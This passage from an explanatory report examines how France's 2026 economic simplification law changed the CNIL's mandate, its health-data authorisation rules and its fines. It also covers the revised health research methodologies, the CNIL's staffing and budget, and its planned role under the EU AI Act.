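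She also wanted the law to stay predictable. Companies that have spent money complying with the GDPR do not necessarily gain from a new text whose meaning the courts will take years to settle. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) made a similar argument, warning that badly designed simplification could produce instability as well as deregulation. EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the separate AI omnibus in early May 2026, but in June the Council and the European Parliament were still negotiating the digital omnibus. Developers therefore had to base their plans on the CNIL's guidance without knowing how long the law behind that guidance would stay the same.

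## What the law and procedures changed

Two of the AI Commission's demands, adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate and ending prior authorisation for health data, needed an act of parliament. Six weeks after the AI Commission reported, the government filed a bill that dealt with both. These measures were a small part of the bill, which was meant to simplify economic life and also covered company law, commercial leases and planning. It took two years to pass.

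### Two years in parliament

The economic simplification bill had 28 articles when the government filed it on 24 April 2024, according to CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*, an article for commercial court registrars. The Senate examined it in May and June, but the dissolution of the National Assembly interrupted the work until 22 October. The deputies passed their own version, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2025), on 17 June 2025. A joint committee of the two houses produced a common text in January 2026, which the Assembly adopted on 14 April and the Senate on 15 April.

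It is hard to tell how much the AI Commission influenced the bill. The Ministère de l'Écologie traces the law to simplification work that the government began in 2023, talks with businesses and a public consultation, but does not mention the AI Commission. On 6 March 2024, a week before the AI Commission reported, the economy minister had already announced that he wanted to use AI to halve the length of the commercial code. But a general plan to cut red tape does not explain why the bill asked a data protection authority to consider innovation, and ministers had six weeks after the report to borrow the idea from Recommendation 15. In minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, the chair of the committee on the bill dated its filing to February 2024, which would rule out any influence, but that date is hard to reconcile with the minister's announcement in March.

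After the final votes, more than sixty deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before the president signs it. Socialists and ecologists brought one challenge and a mainly centrist group brought another, according to *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (2026), a note by researchers at Italy's constitutional court. By then the law had grown to 84 articles. On 21 May 2026 the Council struck down 23 of them in full and two in part. It found that many had no link, even an indirect one, with the bill as first filed. The rest took effect as Law no. 2026-403 of 26 May 2026.

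The bill's articles were renumbered in the final text, so they are easy to confuse. The CNIL's mandate was in article 23 of the bill, which became article 59. The CNGTC article mentions that the Council struck down "article 23", but this refers to article 23 of the final text, which was about holding company meetings online. The bill's article 22, on health data, became part of article 54, and its article 23 bis became article 60.

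The health data rules are law. The legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) includes article 54 in its summary of the published text, *Loi n°2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie économique* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells' note, *Economic simplification act*, describes the rules as part of the reform.

It is less certain whether the other two articles, 59 and 60, survived. Neither the CNGTC nor the Corte costituzionale lists them among the articles struck down, but each discusses only a few of the 23. The core of article 59 was in the government's original bill, so the Council could hardly have ruled it unrelated. Article 60 was more at risk because deputies added its consultation duty in committee a year later, though it amends the same part of the Data Protection Act. The account below describes both articles as parliament adopted them in April.

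### What article 59 asks of the CNIL

Article 59 makes several changes to the list of the CNIL's missions in the Data Protection Act. The broadest addition requires the CNIL to take innovation into account "in all areas of its action", which would include inspections and sanctions as well as guidance. Another requires it to use its guidelines, recommendations and standards to promote AI innovation that respects privacy and data protection. A third adds innovation to the CNIL's existing task of following technological change, and specifically mentions algorithms and AI.

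The article also lets the CNIL set up support programmes for organisations that use personal data. The CNIL had been running such programmes since 2021, so the article mainly gives them an explicit legal basis. It does not allow the CNIL to suspend the rules for a project in its sandbox, a limit Denis had pointed out in January 2024.

The confidentiality clause is more novel. In France, anyone can ask a public body for its documents, subject to exceptions. A start-up that joins a support programme may have to show the CNIL where its training data came from, how it filters that data and which legal problems worry it. Article 59 would let the CNIL refuse to release such a file to a competitor or a journalist, and would protect ordinary requests for advice in the same way. The protection does not cover documents about a public service entrusted to the organisation being advised, so a citizen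 could still ask what advice the CNIL gave on an algorithm that allocates benefits.

The clause limits access by outsiders, but it does not stop the CNIL's inspectors from using what its advisers learn. A company with a serious problem may therefore still hesitate to describe it in writing.

### Consultation and larger fines

Article 60 requires the CNIL to prepare its guidelines, recommendations and standards in consultation with public and private bodies that represent the sectors concerned. Bothorel and Travert (2025), in *Amendement n° CS517*, proposed this because the CNIL was not obliged to consult the people affected or study a text's impact beforehand. The CNIL often consulted anyway, including on its AI guidance, and its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists seven consultations launched in 2025. The duty would matter most when the CNIL wanted to publish a text quickly.

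The two deputies also wanted the CNIL to send its annual report to parliament, as most independent authorities do, and article 60 requires this.

Article 60 also raises the maximum fine under the CNIL's simplified procedure for lesser cases, which companies did not ask for. The limit goes from €20,000 to €100,000 for organisations with worldwide turnover above €50 million, plus up to €500 for each day they delay in complying with an order. A large retailer would barely notice a €100,000 fine, but the CNIL relies heavily on this procedure, and the higher limit would let it deal quickly with some cases that now seem too serious for a €20,000 fine.

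### Three views of the mandate

Deputies disagreed about whether a data protection authority should promote innovation at all, and their amendments pulled in different directions.

In *Amendement n° CS1167*, Alloncle and Michoux (2025) proposed that the CNIL "prioritise" innovation rather than take it into account alongside its other roles. They argued that the CNIL's zeal for sanctions discouraged companies already burdened by data protection rules. Their *Amendement n° CS1168* asked it to be flexible in its opinions and sanctions and adapt them to each organisation's means. The committee rejected both amendments. The second was partly reasonable, since a small association cannot manage the same paperwork as a bank, but the GDPR already requires fines to be proportionate. The first would have put innovation above the CNIL's other roles, including protecting rights, which would have been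 very difficult to reconcile with the GDPR.

Terlier and Bothorel (2025), in *Amendement n° CS224*, accepted the new mission but wanted technology-neutral wording. They thought the Senate's added references to AI were premature because the EU's AI Act already divided responsibility for AI among several authorities. The committee agreed and removed the references from one paragraph, but they were back in the text that both houses adopted in April 2026. The difference is mostly symbolic, since a general duty to consider innovation already covers AI.

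Bonnet, Belluco and other ecologist deputies (2025) opposed the mission itself. In *Amendement n° 2229 (Rect)*, they argued that the CNIL's job is to study how innovation affects people's rights and freedoms, and that the law already told it to follow new technology. The CNIL's 2025 report lists one signatory, Julie Ozenne, as a member of its college. Deputies from the left-wing LFI-NFP group went further and proposed deleting the whole article in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. They called the article useless at best and harmful at worst, partly because nobody had defined "innovation".

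The ecologists' objection about the CNIL's roles had merit, because people may trust the CNIL less when it clears a product of a breach if it also promotes that type of product. The final text only partly addresses this problem. Its sentence on AI refers to innovation that respects privacy, which few people would object to, but its broader sentence on all areas of the CNIL's work has no such condition.

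### What the duty could change in a real decision

French law cannot loosen the GDPR, which also requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. Parliament can therefore give the CNIL missions but cannot tell it how to decide a case. The new duty can matter only where EU law leaves the CNIL a choice.

If the CNIL revised MR-004, the reference methodology for studies that reuse existing patient records, it would have to decide how long hospitals may keep the data after their last publication. The limit has been two years. The GDPR forbids keeping data longer than the purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. Under article 59, the CNIL would have to consider how a short limit would burden researchers, and under article 60 it would have to consult the sector first. It might settle on five years with stricter security. It could also keep the two-year limit, provided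 it had considered that burden.

The CNIL has much less room to consider innovation when it imposes a sanction. If a company has trained a model on records it had no right to use, the model's benefits do not make the collection lawful. The CNIL might give the company longer to comply, but it could already do that. The company could perhaps argue in court that the CNIL had ignored innovation, but that argument would be hard to win because article 59 does not specify how much weight innovation should carry.

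### Health data before and after

Under the new rules on health data, a project must normally comply with one of the CNIL's standards, and the organisation declares this compliance to the CNIL before the project starts. The standards for research are called reference methodologies. A project that does not comply with a standard may go ahead "by derogation" once the CNIL has authorised it.

This change is smaller than it seems. In a May 2024 consultation paper, the CNIL (2024) already described authorisation as the exception, for projects outside the 13 standards it had adopted. Hogan Lovells also found that the reform largely reflects existing practice. The table applies the April text to the hospital that wanted to predict heart failure from old patient records.

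| Situation | Early 2024 | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| The study meets every condition of MR-004 | Declaration to the CNIL | Declaration to the CNIL |
| The study misses one condition | CNIL authorisation | CNIL authorisation |
| Scientific and ethical opinion before authorisation | CESREES, the national committee | A local committee's favourable opinion may be enough, under conditions set by decree |
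| Another organisation holds the records | No deadline in the Data Protection Act for handing them over | Three months, renewable once, from late November 2027 |

The change in the third row could remove the national committee's review, saving the hospital at most one of the five months that the reviews could take. The hospital's own committee would have to meet national rules on its membership and working methods, and smaller hospitals may struggle to find enough qualified people.

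The duty to hand over records, in the last row, may turn out to be more important. A researcher can have every approval and still wait for another hospital to release its records, and the AI Commission had noticed that hospitals were trying to earn money from theirs. The duty applies once a project has an authorisation or a declaration, with an exception for defence. It deals with a delay for which the CNIL was never responsible.

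The law also requires the CNIL to publish a programme of the standards it plans to write, including standards for the most common types of project. Ministers and representative bodies may propose new standards, which gives researchers a way to press for one on, for example, training AI models with hospital images. Much of the law's effect depends on the decrees and on how many standards the CNIL has time to write.

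Hogan Lovells explains that in certain studies that reuse data from earlier care or research, researchers can inform the people concerned and let them object instead of asking for consent again. Some patients will therefore have less say. A company testing a new diagnostic tool, for example, could use this procedure to include former patients as one of its study groups.

Parliament therefore kept prior authorisation, although the detailed explanation of Recommendation 15 had proposed abolishing it. The law is closer to the AI Commission's summary, which called for ending only "certain" authorisations, but it mostly leaves it to the CNIL to reduce their number.

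### The reference methodologies of May 2026

The CNIL revised two of these methodologies, and the new versions appeared in the Official Journal on 23 May 2026, three days before the law was promulgated. MR-001 covers research that needs the patient's consent, such as most clinical trials, and MR-003 covers certain studies that observe patients without requiring consent. The CNIL had begun consulting on its health standards two years earlier and did not need the new law to revise them.

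Some of the changes widen the simplified route. *CNIL Updates Two Standards for Health Research*, an analysis on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that a research site can now be the patient's home as well as a hospital. The new versions also expressly allow several organisations to share responsibility for a study and to inform participants electronically. According to Hogan Lovells' *Health research*, they also clarify that sponsors established abroad can use the methodologies if some participants are in France.

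The methodologies offer limited help to trials run from patients' homes. According to Inside Privacy, they still do not seem to allow research staff to work in the home, and they do not cover the technical data these trials produce, such as computer logs. A trial built around an app may therefore still need authorisation.

Other changes add to the sponsor's work. Sponsors must tell participants which countries will receive their data and explain why a contractor can see details such as names or bank accounts. They must also have a way to find a participant's data when that person asks to exercise a right. New annexes set common requirements for security and quality control, and Pearl Cohen's *CNIL Overhauls Health Research Privacy Rules to Combat Digital Threats* highlights multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These conditions are sensible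 for medical files, but each is one more that a project can fail to meet. Hogan Lovells confirms that a single failure still leads to an authorisation request and a lengthy procedure, the same problem the AI Commission had complained about.

The revision did not cover MR-004, so teams training models on existing hospital records gained little from it. These teams are among the researchers the AI Commission most wanted to help.

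### Faster answers, but with what staff?

None of the three articles shortens the CNIL's time limits. The CNIL dealt with 1,351 requests for advice in 2025, but its key figures for the year do not include response times, so there is still no good measure of whether it has become faster. In autumn 2025 it began a review of its priorities and involved all its staff in looking for sources of delay. It reports that the review has led to practical measures, but gives no figures on them.

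The CNIL received more complaints in 2025 (20,150) than it dealt with (18,123). Its staff grew from 225 in 2020 to 288 in 2023, or about 21 posts a year. Growth then slowed to seven or eight posts a year, bringing the total to 303 in 2025, even though the AI Commission had asked for more resources in 2024. The CNIL got six new posts in 2025, instead of the ten in earlier budget plans, and none for 2026.

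Most of those six posts went to complaints, sanctions and the general secretariat, and one went to public information. None went to the AI department, which had six people in May 2026, compared with five when the CNIL announced it in 2023. In the annual report, Denis wrote that new European laws had greatly increased the workload without a matching increase in staff or equipment.

The CNIL had €30.2 million in 2025, of which €26 million went on pay. After fixed running costs, only about €500,000 was left for innovative projects. The AI Commission had proposed €16 million over five years for Recommendation 15. If the CNIL received all of it, the money would cover about 37 more people over that period, at its average pay cost of roughly €86,000 a post each year.

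The AI Commission asked for a broader college, but the law still allocates the 18 seats as before. Five members do not come from the courts, parliament or another public body. They are Denis and four academics or researchers, including Claude Castelluccia of the computing institute Inria, who covers AI, and Fabien Tarissan of the national research centre CNRS, who covers cybersecurity and new technology. The college has some of the research expertise that the AI Commission wanted, but none of the five comes from a technology company.

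### A larger role under the AI Act

The AI Commission also wanted data and digital regulators to coordinate their work, and it opposed giving one authority responsibility for the whole EU AI Act. The government's plan follows that approach but gives the CNIL a large share of it. In 2025 France designated the CNIL as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the act, which allows it to report concerns about high-risk AI systems and to check them.

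Under the plan, the CNIL would also check that nobody uses the AI systems that the act bans. It would become a market surveillance authority, which monitors products on sale or in use, for many high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, migration and policing. Parliament was still examining the plan in May 2026.

The CNIL would share this work with Arcom and the DGCCRF, the government's consumer protection and anti-fraud service. A company selling software to sort job applications could then deal with the CNIL on both personal data and the AI Act, which should make contradictory advice less likely. When two regulators are involved, they will need procedures for agreeing on an answer, and Denis conceded that many of these do not exist yet.

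The CNIL's cooperation with other authorities has advanced further in some fields than in others. Bossi Malafosse reports in *The CNIL and the French National Authority for Health join forces* that the CNIL signed an agreement on digital health with HAS, the national health authority, in March 2026. A year earlier, the CNIL had held a seminar on generative AI with the competition authority. The national network of digital regulators also meets, but in 2025 it worked on protecting children online.

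The new role will also change the CNIL's relationship with AI developers. Denis expects the CNIL to advise them, certify some systems, inspect others and punish bad practice, and she acknowledged that its AI department would have to grow to do this. Certification would bring back a form of official approval in part of the AI market, while the simplification law is meant to make such approval rarer in health research.
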